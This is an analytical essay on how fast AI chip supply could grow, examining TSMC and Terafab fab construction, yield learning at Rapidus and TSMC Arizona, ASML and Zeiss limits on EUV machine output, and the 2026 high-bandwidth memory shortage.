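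TSMC plans to increase its capacity for 2 nm and A16, a close successor, by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. This would multiply capacity by 2.9 in two years, but a new process always grows fast at first because it starts from almost nothing. TSMC only began mass-producing 2 nm chips in late 2025, and five 2 nm fabs were due to start ramping up production in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Even in the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm brought in just 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue.

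The growth should slow as the base gets larger. TSMC expects its yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. If the 70% average still holds, growth in 2028 would be less than 45%. Some of TSMC's other growth comes from converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips, which adds 3 nm capacity but reduces 5 nm capacity. Dean's estimate that TSMC's total capacity grows about 15% a year is a better starting point for judging scenarios, although the current building programme may raise that rate.

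TSMC roughly doubled the number of phases it was building, but the time to build each one barely changed. In April 2026, Wei still gave a build time of two to three years. The date for the second Arizona fab has moved from "the second half of 2027" to the third quarter, a gain of a few months at most. We would expect this if companies find it much easier to build more fabs at once than to build each one faster.

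That is encouraging for people who expect fast growth after AGI, but doubling once is much easier than doubling repeatedly. If TSMC doubled its pace every year, it would go from nine phases in 2026 to 18 in 2027 and 72 in 2029. Human builders and today's suppliers almost certainly couldn't manage that. An economy with robot builders might, if it could also make enough chipmaking equipment to fill the fabs.

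### Musk's Terafab

Terafab, a joint venture between Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla, is an ambitious attempt to beat the usual lead times. Construction in Texas had begun by mid-August 2026, according to Jin's *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* (2026). Six weeks later, crews had poured concrete foundations and were preparing steel reinforcement for the next sections, according to Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026).

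Musk is aiming for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, though he put "big error bars" on the date, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). That would be about two years after construction began, whereas the average American fab of the 2010s took two and a half years just to start production. By Wei's rule of thumb, Terafab would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. An experienced chip analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects the project to take five to ten years.

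The planned scale is even harder to believe than the schedule. Musk wants Terafab to produce a terawatt of computing power a year, enough for a thousand one-gigawatt data centres. By Patel's figures for Nvidia's Rubin, this would take about 14 million memory wafers and 4.6 million 3 nm wafers a month. The 3 nm wafers alone are more than three times SEMI's forecast for world capacity at 7 nm and below in 2028. A plant making a million wafers a month, all of them 3 nm, would supply the processors for about 220 gigawatts a year. Chips that draw more power per wafer would raise that figure, but probably not to a terawatt.

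The budget suggests a much smaller plant. Tom's Hardware reports a first investment of $16.8 billion (*Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*), and Jin reported that the total could reach $119 billion. Deloitte estimates that a leading-edge fab producing 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month costs $10 billion to $12 billion. At that price, $119 billion would buy capacity for about 200,000 to 300,000 wafers a month. That would still be one of the largest chip plants in the world, but it would have only about a twentieth of the capacity the terawatt target requires for processors alone.

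Terafab may end up relying on TSMC, the company it was supposed to compete with. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the plant's capacity, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any fab it was involved in. An experienced operator probably couldn't speed up construction much, but it could make a big difference once the machines were installed.

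## How a new fab learns to make working chips

If Musk equipped Terafab with exactly the machines TSMC uses, it would still deliver almost nothing at first. The first wafers would take months to pass through, and most of the chips on them probably wouldn't work. Engineers would have to find out why, change something and try again. Coleman estimates that this trial and error takes one to two years for a leading-edge process, but a fab that copies an existing process may be able to skip most of it.

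### Where a wafer spends its time

A 2 nm wafer typically takes about 120 days to get through the fab, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, gives 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

Wafers spend most of the production cycle waiting. They travel in lots of 25, and no wafer moves on until the machine has finished the whole lot. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, says a lithography machine may need only a minute per wafer but still hold the lot for 45 minutes. The industry association counts up to 1,400 steps. At 45 minutes each, they would take about 44 days, leaving 76 days of waiting in a 120-day cycle. This estimate is rough because some steps take much longer than others. It makes the full cycle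 about 2.7 times as long as it would be without waits, which fits a reader's comment under the article that good fabs often aim for two to three times.

The waits are long because fabs keep their expensive machines busy. In the simplest queueing model, where lots arrive at random and processing times vary,

time at a machine = processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. A lot spends 2.5 times its processing time at a machine that is busy 60% of the time, and ten times at one that is busy 90% of the time. Real fabs do better than this because identical machines can share a queue, but their cycle times also rise steeply as they approach full capacity. A fab can always speed up its wafers by starting fewer of them.

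Better scheduling could remove some of the 76 days of waiting without that sacrifice, for example by predicting breakdowns and sending lots to other machines. Fabs already use software to assign lots to machines, so they may have already made the easy gains. Halving the waiting time would cut the cycle to about 82 days.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips, promises a cycle time of 50 days, or 15 for urgent lots. It plans to process wafers one at a time at every step, whereas other fabs put whole batches through some machines. Slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus cite a simulation from 2000 in which this change cut cycle time by 40%, or by 60% with lots of 13 wafers. A 60% cut would shorten a 120-day cycle to 48 days, so the target is at least plausible. However, some machines process fewer wafers an hour this way, and the equipment costs more, as Tom's Hardware's *Japanese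 chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* explains.

Little's law relates cycle time to the number of wafers inside the fab:

wafers in progress = start rate × cycle time

In an example from Semiconductor Engineering, a fab that processes 4,000 lots a month with a three-month cycle has 12,000 lots, or 300,000 wafers, in progress.

With a shorter cycle, a fab would have fewer wafers in progress and so lose fewer to a mistake. If a fault shows up only in the final tests, the fab may already have repeated it on every wafer that has passed the faulty step. Rapidus plans to make 25,000 wafers a month. With a four-month cycle, it would have 100,000 in progress, worth $2 billion to $3 billion when finished at the prices in Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. A new fab therefore has good reason to start with few wafers and add more as yield improves. If chips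 became far more valuable after AGI, companies might accept much more scrap to get the first working ones sooner.

### From defects to yield

The simplest formula for yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a chip:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Y is the yield, A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. An H100 has an area of about 8 cm². The last column below assumes that 60 chips of this size fit on a wafer.

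| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | Wafers needed for 1,000 working chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | 910 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 184 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 83 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 37 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 25 |

Actual yields are often better than this. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and designers can include spare sections so that a chip with a defect can still be sold. Smaller chips are also less likely to contain a defect.

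Reducing defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm² gives a fab about 25 times as many working chips from the same machines. Removing all the remaining defects would then slightly more than double output. AI could therefore help a struggling fab far more than one that already works well, but each of these gains can happen only once.

TSMC's recent processes have quickly reached about 0.1 defects per cm². Its 7 nm process was down to 0.09 three quarters after volume production began, Cutress reported in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (2020). Its 5 nm process was at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, before the first phones with 5 nm processors went on sale. By the formula, an 8 cm² chip would have had a yield of 41–45% at those densities. Part of the improvement may have come from EUV, which replaced about four DUV steps with one, leaving fewer steps that could introduce defects.

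Much of this learning happens before volume production starts. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a TSMC chart that tracks defects in four process generations, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. Defects fall steeply in all four. TSMC said its 2 nm process had fewer defects than 7, 5 or 3 nm at the same stage, but the article describes the chart as showing 2 nm starting out worse than 5 nm. TSMC also says 2 nm yields have improved faster than 3 nm yields did (TechNode).

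New processes don't always go this well. Intel lost a three-year lead over its competitors at 10 nm, which SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* attributes partly to Intel's decision not to use EUV. Intel also switched some of its wiring to cobalt, even though Applied Materials, which makes the machines for that step, had warned that they weren't ready.

### Learning in rounds

With a three-month cycle, engineers can complete only about four full rounds of trial and error a year, and a 120-day cycle allows three. How long they take to reach a good yield depends on how much they learn from each round as well as how long it lasts. Suppose a fab has to get from 0.5 defects per cm² to 0.1, and the analysis takes no time:

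| Reduction in defects per round | Rounds needed | Time with a 120-day cycle | Time with a 50-day cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5 | 20 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 3 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 80% | 1 | 4 months | Under 2 months |

The reductions are illustrative, but the first two rows match Coleman's one to two years quite well. AI would save far more time by choosing changes that remove 80% of defects in one round than by analysing the same experiments instantly. Even then, the fab would need one full run to confirm that the changes worked.

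Engineers can test several ideas per round by processing different wafers in the same lot with different settings, and they can start new lots every day without waiting for the old ones to finish. AGI could presumably design and keep track of far more of these parallel experiments than people can. But an experiment whose design depends on the result of an earlier one has to wait for that result.

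Partial runs help too, because engineers can measure a wafer after just a few steps. Rapidus started its first lot in June 2025 and had results from working transistors 12 days later, according to Converge Digest. It was presumably this fast because engineers can test a transistor before the fab adds most of the wiring above it.

### What happened at Rapidus

Rapidus is the closest thing to a real test of whether AI and better data can shorten this process. It handles each wafer separately, so it can adjust one, inspect it and, if the change works, apply it to later wafers. Rapidus (2025) said it would train AI models on the extra data to raise yields. Futurum, an analyst firm, says advanced processes now take about a year to reach a commercial yield after a customer's design is ready for manufacture, while mature ones take three to six months. Rapidus is aiming for three to six months.

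Rapidus is behind schedule. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had not made a working SRAM cell by November 2026, although it had planned to do so by that summer. SRAM is the fast memory built into a processor. Each cell needs several closely matched transistors, so making transistors that worked wasn't enough. An advanced processor can contain hundreds of millions of these cells.

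In December, Rapidus postponed production of some of its most advanced chips until the year ending March 2029 or later. The company attributed the delay to customers asking for more demanding specifications, and still expects to start making other chips by March 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026).

The SRAM problem supports Coleman's argument that the steps interact in ways nobody can yet simulate. Statistics also support his point that some failures appear only at volume. If a fault affects one wafer in a thousand, a test lot of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of containing it, while a fab running 1,000 wafers a day will produce about one faulty wafer daily. Better analysis of the test lot can't find the fault if none of its wafers have it. TSMC likewise says that high volume and a wide variety of products speed up its learning most.

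But TSMC has mass-produced 2 nm chips with the same general type of transistor that Rapidus is using, so physics and cycle times can't explain the whole difference between them. TSMC has decades of records and experienced engineers, and could apply much of what it learned from older transistors to the new ones. An AGI with access to those records might need far fewer rounds of testing than Rapidus. Without them, even a very intelligent AGI would have to rediscover much of what TSMC already knows.

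### Copying a process that already works

Under Intel's "Copy Exactly" method, a new fab duplicates the machines, settings and procedures of the fab that developed the process.

TSMC's first Arizona fab shows how much time this can save. It began trial production with a 4 nm process in April 2024 (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs*). By October, its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, the head of TSMC's American division told a webinar (Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024)). Six months is only enough time for one or two full runs in sequence. The yield figure comes from the company and describes early production, but it suggests that not every new fab needs one to two years of trial and error.

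Rapidus also copied a process, in a sense. It sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in New York to learn the 2 nm process, and about 80 of them later returned to transfer it to Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. TSMC copied a process it was already running in volume, but Rapidus took its process from a research site and had to work out how to mass-produce chips with it.

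Several fabs can also ramp up the same process at once and share what they learn. TSMC is doing this with its five 2 nm fabs, whereas the first version of 3 nm started at two or three. According to Tom's Hardware, however, TSMC expected 2 nm's first-year wafer capacity to be only 45% higher than 3 nm's. This is probably partly because some of the fabs were due to start late in the year. The expansion is also expensive at first. In July 2026, TSMC expected the 2 nm ramp to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin the following quarter.

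For growth after AGI, Arizona is a better guide than Rapidus as long as companies keep building copies of existing fabs. Learning would then add perhaps half a year to each project. Wei's figure of one to two years for a full ramp is longer, but it includes time to install the rest of the machines. In Binder's one-sector formula, shortening the effective lag from two years to one and a half would raise growth from 0.37 to 0.42 a year, a useful but fairly small gain.

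A fab that copies an old process gives up the improvements a new one would bring. Dean assumes that chip efficiency rises 35% a year, and some of that gain comes from new processes. If companies copied 2 nm fabs for a decade, they would have to get that part of the gain from better chip designs instead. They could also develop new processes at a few sites while building copies everywhere else, much as TSMC already does.

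A copied fab also needs the same kinds of machines as the original. If an automated economy couldn't get enough of them from today's suppliers and built its own, each new type of machine would behave a little differently, and the fabs would have to relearn the steps that used it.

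## How many lithography machines can be made

ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, expects to ship about 65 of its standard models in 2026. Even if robots could build cleanrooms quickly, the number of new leading-edge fabs would depend on how many more machines ASML could make.

### What goes into an EUV machine

Patel describes an EUV machine as having four main parts: a light source, a set of mirrors, a stage that holds the mask and a stage that holds the wafer.

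The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The source fires three laser pulses at each falling droplet of tin. The first two spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes it give off EUV light.

Glass absorbs light of this wavelength, so the machine has to focus it with curved mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors. Patel estimates that each machine needs about 18, so 65 machines need nearly 1,200. Each mirror has a coating of many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in the coating or the curvature can spoil the image.

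The stage that carries the mask (also called the reticle) comes from Connecticut, and the stage that carries the wafer comes from Europe. The machine sweeps the mask and the wafer in opposite directions to expose a rectangle of 26 by 33 mm, then moves the wafer and repeats this dozens of times per wafer. Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times the acceleration of gravity. They also have to stay accurate to within a nanometre to keep the chip's layers aligned to about 3 nm.

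ASML has been taking about 22 weeks to build a machine and is trying to cut this to 15 or 16, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). If reassembly at the fab takes another three or four months, as Coleman estimates, a machine starts work eight or nine months after ASML begins building it. The shorter build time would cut this to about seven months.

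### Machines per gigawatt

In March 2026, Patel worked out how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems a year. The 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips need about 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million in total. Memory and 5 nm chips bring the total to roughly 2 million, which implies about five exposures for each of the other 176,000 wafers. He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

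75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. The machines last many years, so the same three or four could supply another gigawatt the following year.

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is far below ASML's ratings of 160 for the NXE:3600D, which it is phasing out, and 220 for the newer NXE:3800E. Those ratings assume a light dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Fabs often use a higher dose on their finest layers, which takes longer, and machines also lose time to test wafers and mask changes. Even so, 75 is probably too low for the newest machines. Patel said he ignored throughput improvements to keep the calculation simple.

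| Wafers an hour | Exposures per machine a year | Machines per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year from 100 machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 (Patel) | 590,000 | 3.4 | 30 |
| 100 | 790,000 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 160 (NXE:3600D as rated) | 1.26 million | 1.6 | 63 |
| 220 (NXE:3800E as rated) | 1.73 million | 1.2 | 87 |

Each gigawatt could require more EUV machines if wafers need more EUV exposures. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July 2026 that memory makers are replacing several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure on more of their layers (Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026)). If the memory and 5 nm wafers needed eight EUV exposures each instead of five, a gigawatt would take 2.5 million exposures, or 4.2 machines at Patel's speed.

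Musk's target of a terawatt a year from Terafab would take about 3,400 machines on Patel's figures, more than ten times as many as the world had in early 2026. At ASML's best rated speed, it would take about 1,150. OpenAI's Sam Altman has a much smaller goal of a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about 175 machines at the speed Patel assumes. That is a quarter of the 700 machines Patel expects to be in use by then.

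Lithography machines are a small part of the cost of a data centre. Patel prices them at $300 million to $400 million each, so the three and a half needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centre costs roughly $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, it would add only 2–3% to the cost of the first gigawatt, and less to later ones.

### What ASML plans to make

In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it would add 30% to its capacity for standard EUV machines in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. From about 65 machines in 2026, that would mean about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. The same percentages apply to its most advanced DUV machines, of which it makes about 130 a year.

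Customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told reporters that the plan also allowed for Terafab's needs.

Demand overtook the plan after three months. In October, Fouquet said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and even 2030. ASML is now looking for ways to raise output by more than 30% in 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes Fouquet as looking for extra capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond", which suggests it was already too late to add many machines in 2027.

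These plans give the following number of standard EUV machines in use, starting from the middle of Patel's range of 250 to 300:

| Year | Machines at the start | Shipped during the year | Machines at the end | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 275 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 340 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 425 | 110 | 535 | 26% |

The table assumes that nobody retires a machine. This seems reasonable, since Patel expects that in 2030 fabs will still be using machines from 2020. The table also counts machines when they ship, so those shipped in late 2028 wouldn't make chips until 2029.

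Growth of 25% a year is respectable for such complicated equipment, but far too slow to double the installed base in a year. To do that during 2029, ASML would have to ship about 535 machines, roughly five times as many as it might make in 2028.

Fouquet said in July that ASML could reach 110 machines a year by making better use of its existing cleanrooms, and the shorter build time probably accounts for most of the increase. If ASML makes 65 machines a year and each takes up space for 22 weeks, about 27 or 28 are under assembly at any moment. With a build time of 15 or 16 weeks, ASML could make about 90 a year in the same space. That is enough for 2027 but not for 2028, when it would need a 13-week build time or room for about five more machines. Floor space may limit ASML's output, in which case building each machine faster also lets it build more of them, whereas shortening a fab's cycle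 time does not raise the fab's output.

ASML is building a second campus in Eindhoven, but it probably won't add any machines before 2029. ASML broke ground in September 2026 and plans a "flow factory" there that borrows production methods from car and aircraft makers (ASML, 2026). It expects to finish the first phase in 2029, and Euronext reported that this phase includes cleanroom space. In March, ASML had still hoped to have the first 5,000 employees there by early 2028. It couldn't start building until the city had changed its zoning plan and the province had granted a permit for nitrogen emissions, according to *ASML's BIC expansion gets the final green light* (Roos, 2026).

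### Physics, skill and caution

Zeiss may limit production more than ASML's own factory does. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML says in its annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can make. Zeiss is the only supplier of the machines' optics, and it can build the finished optical columns at only two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar.

Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres of production and related space at Oberkochen and a new factory in Wetzlar (Zeiss 2026). It broke ground at Oberkochen in May 2022. Staff moved into a new office building there in July 2026, and the other buildings will open in stages. The average fab goes from groundbreaking to production in half the time Zeiss took to open that office building, so Zeiss could presumably have built faster if it had treated the project as more urgent.

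Zeiss spends months machining each mirror for High-NA machines, the newest kind of EUV machine, which can print finer patterns. These mirrors weigh several hundred kilograms, about ten times as much as standard ones. Zeiss then checks them in a vacuum chamber that has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tons. Tom's Hardware points out that extra floor space doesn't shorten any of these steps.

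Zeiss can still work on more mirrors at once, so the months of machining delay extra output but don't cap it. Physics explains ASML's slow response to new orders much better than it explains why ASML makes 65 machines a year instead of 300. The test chambers are more of a problem, because expanding mirror production could mean first building more of these complicated machines.

Skilled labour is harder to expand than floor space. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics. He calls their work "artisanal" and says nobody could train replacements quickly. The problem extends well beyond Zeiss. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers, and Patel puts the number at over 10,000 including the suppliers' own suppliers. A delay at any supplier of an essential part could hold up the whole machine.

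Much of the slow growth, though, comes from companies that didn't expect to need more machines. ASML said at its 2022 investor day that it wanted capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* doubted that ASML could ship that many or that customers would want them. In 2026, ASML still expects to ship only about 65. Weak demand probably explains a lot of the shortfall, since TSMC cut its capital spending in both 2023 and 2024. If ASML and its suppliers had built capacity for 90 machines a year, they would have had idle factories for a couple of years but been much better prepared for the AI boom.

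ASML's sales forecasts show how suddenly its expectations changed:

| When | ASML's forecast for 2026 sales |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025 | No lower than in 2025 |
| April 2026 | At least €36 billion |
| July 2026 | €43 billion to €45 billion |
| October 2026 | €44 billion to €45 billion |

ASML (2025) said only that 2026 sales would not fall below the 2025 total, which was €32.7 billion. The company now expects them to grow by 35–38%. The April forecast, from ASML (2026), was also much too low. The longer-term forecasts were cautious too. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* gave a range of €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030, and ASML now expects to reach the bottom of that range four years early. Sales include services and reflect prices, so the number of machines grew more slowly, but a company with these forecasts had little reason to prepare to make hundreds of EUV machines a year.

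Outside forecasts also soon looked too low. In March 2026, Patel thought that ASML would make about 80 machines in 2027 and just over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if its supply chain expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML was looking into making 110 in 2028. Patel blames part of the problem on caution along the supply chain. Nvidia plans for slightly less computing power than AI companies ask for, and each supplier further down the chain reduces the number again. By the time the orders reach Zeiss, he says, its managers consider going from 60 machines a year to 100 a big expansion.

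In July, Dassen described 85 machines in 2027 as the balance between what customers were asking for and what ASML was asking of its suppliers. He said ASML would try to make more if customers wanted considerably more. By October they did, and ASML couldn't promise the extra machines. Caution alone therefore no longer explains the limit on output, although earlier caution is partly why there is so little spare capacity now.

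ASML has tried to reduce the risk for its most important supplier. At the end of 2025 it had lent Zeiss's chip division €1.91 billion, up from €1.44 billion a year earlier, and had paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics. The loans for new plant and equipment are interest-free, and repayments vary with Zeiss's revenue. AI companies could afford to fund much larger expansions, because the machines cost little compared with the data centres that use their chips.

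After AGI, large prepaid orders could remove most of the suppliers' caution about expanding, but the shortage of skilled workers might take longer to solve. To learn to polish and test EUV mirrors, an AI would need access to Zeiss's records, help from the people who do the work now, robots dexterous enough for the work, and practice on real mirrors, which take months each. Once it had learned, a company could run as many copies of it as it liked. Nobody has seen how quickly ASML's suppliers could grow if they all prepared at once for five times as many machines, so their growth over the past few years is a poor guide to their maximum speed. It is a better guide to the first two or three years after AGI, when most new machines would come from plants that already existed or were under construction.

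### How chip output can outgrow the machines

AI computing power can grow faster than the number of EUV machines for a while, partly because the machines are improving. Dassen said in July that with 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, ASML would add about 45% more wafer capacity. ASML is running out of the Zeiss optics for its older D model, and from 2027 it will ship mainly the faster E and F models, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

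The effect on total capacity is smaller, because most of the machines in use will be older. If the existing machines were all as fast as those shipped in 2026, total exposure capacity would grow about 28% in 2027, compared with 25% for the number of machines. If the machines from before 2026 are a fifth slower, capacity would grow by a third.

ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. Upgrades and servicing brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than ASML had forecast, because customers wanted more output from their existing machines. Upgrades are attractive in a shortage because they don't require a new cleanroom or a full set of new mirrors. Patel expects light sources to go from 500 watts to 1,000, which would halve the time it takes to deliver a given dose of light. Throughput would less than double, because the machine also spends time moving and aligning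 wafers.

High-NA machines could also help, because they can print in one exposure some patterns that need several on a standard machine. Intel now uses them for certain layers of a processor in volume production, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But their optics are about seven times as large and heavy as those in a standard machine. If the two kinds compete for the same people and equipment at Zeiss, each High-NA machine might displace more than one standard machine.

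Chip design is a second source of growth. Dean estimated that AI chips do about 35% more computing per unit of silicon each year. Combined with 28% growth in exposure capacity, this would increase computing power about 1.7-fold a year, even if AI's share of the machines stayed the same. That is slightly optimistic, because newer processes tend to need more EUV exposures per wafer.

AI's share of the machines would also have to grow by about 45% a year to sustain the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Juniewicz and You measured. That capacity would have to come mainly from machines used to make chips for phones and PCs.

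Patel thinks there is hardly any manufacturing capacity left to take from phones and PCs. They used to account for most of the chip industry, but Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix. The host of his interview quoted a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have more than 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027.

Patel's count of machines suggests there is more room than that. He estimates that American data centres are adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.4 EUV machines per gigawatt, making the chips for this new capacity would occupy about 68 machines, only 20–25% of those in use during the year. This figure is rough because it leaves out other countries and treats every chip as a Rubin. If the machines are faster than Patel assumes, AI's share is smaller.

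Both could be true if AI chips take up most of the 3 nm lines while many other EUV machines make 2 nm phone chips, PC processors and ordinary memory. Chipmakers can move capacity between these uses, but it takes time. Apple, for example, used most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2025 and is now moving to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm capacity for AI chips. AI companies would have to wait for moves like this, or for chipmakers to convert more lines.

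TSMC has its own reasons to shift capacity to AI chips slowly. Patel says it prefers to give Amazon capacity for ordinary server processors rather than AI chips because it expects demand for the server processors to be steadier. When Google asked for more AI chips late in 2025, TSMC said Google could perhaps have 5–10% more in 2026. Phone and PC makers also have long-term contracts, so even a customer willing to pay far more can't take over their capacity immediately.

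If AI used 20–25% of EUV capacity in 2026 and its share grew 45% a year, it would use 42–53% in 2028. AI computing power could therefore keep growing at its present rate until then under ASML's current plans, if phone and PC makers gave up that much capacity and memory supply kept pace. After 2028, AI's share could roughly double only once more.

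## Memory and packaging plants

A processor adds no usable computing power until a packaging plant has joined it to memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. They could have outbid phone makers for more processors, but the extra ones would have sat in storage for lack of memory.

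### Why AI chips need stacked memory

The speed of an AI chip often depends on how fast it can read from memory. Patel gives figures for HBM4, the version in Rubin. Each stack has 2,048 data connections, and each connection carries about 10 billion bits a second:

2,048 × 10 billion / 8 ≈ 2.5 trillion bytes a second

Only 64 or 128 connections to ordinary memory fit along the same length of the processor's edge. At best, ordinary memory delivers about 128 billion bytes a second, a twentieth as much. A processor that relied on it would spend most of its time waiting for data.

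HBM's speed requires a lot of silicon. The holes for the vertical electrodes and the circuits for the connections take up space that could otherwise store data. Stacking also wastes good chips. If each chip in a stack of 12 has a 99% chance of working after assembly, the whole stack has an 89% chance, and at 97% per chip the figure falls to 69%. Micron says HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio rises with each generation (S&P Global, 2026).

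Nvidia's B300 processor has 288 GB of HBM, and an iPhone has about 12 GB of ordinary memory. If HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, the memory in one B300 takes as much wafer area as the memory in 72 to 96 iPhones.

Patel estimates that each gigawatt takes 170,000 memory wafers, which is about three for every 3 nm wafer. He expects American data centres to add 20 gigawatts in 2026, which would take about 280,000 memory wafers a month if all the chips were Rubins. Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week would take about 740,000 a month, the output of seven or eight very large fabs.

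Running models more slowly would get more work out of the same supply of memory. Patel thinks Anthropic could cut the price of its best model by a factor of four or five by running it at about half speed on the same hardware, but says customers don't want a slow model. After AGI, a company with plenty of work and too little memory might choose the slower speed.

### The shortage of 2026

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make about 95% of the world's DRAM, the memory chips used in HBM stacks, according to Fortune (2026). During one of the industry's busts, in 2023, they lost money and stopped building new fabs. Patel says it was clear in 2024 that models with longer contexts would need much more memory, but prices took about a year to respond. The companies then waited another three to six months before starting new fabs, which take two years to build. By this account, more than a third of the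 delay came before construction began.

By March 2026, the price of ordinary DRAM had tripled to about $12 per gigabyte. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron's revenue in the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year was almost five times as high as a year earlier, and that its gross margin reached 87%. Most of the revenue growth must have come from higher prices, since no company can increase its output that much in a year without new fabs.

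Lack of money clearly isn't limiting the supply of memory. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in the whole year, about six weeks of profit at that rate. Customers have also reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and even for the EUV machines, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026).

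The expected end of the memory shortage has moved later. In October 2025, SK hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027* (2025). A year later, it warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030. The two forecasts aren't quite comparable because the first covered only HBM. SK hynix also benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because that makes them more willing to sign long-term contracts. It already has contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

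Patel doesn't expect new fabs to make much difference until late 2027 or 2028, and the companies' plans mostly agree:

- SK hynix has the earliest of the large additions, an extension called M15X at an existing site. It started installing machines there in late 2025 and planned to begin production in 2026, TrendForce reported. In August 2026, it announced two more fabs costing $38 billion, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix is spending $38 billion to build two new chip fabs* (2026).
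- Micron said in September 2025 that its first new fab in Idaho would produce wafers in the second half of 2027. It had only just begun designing the second, which would add capacity beyond 2028.
- Samsung is investing $34 billion in HBM, but Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, warns that the new plants across the industry could open into a glut.

SK hynix has also brought forward the schedule for its huge Yongin site by 12 years, and says even this won't meet the demand it expects (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Faster construction can't explain the change, because the building takes only two years to construct. The old schedule must have depended mainly on how much memory SK hynix thought it could sell.

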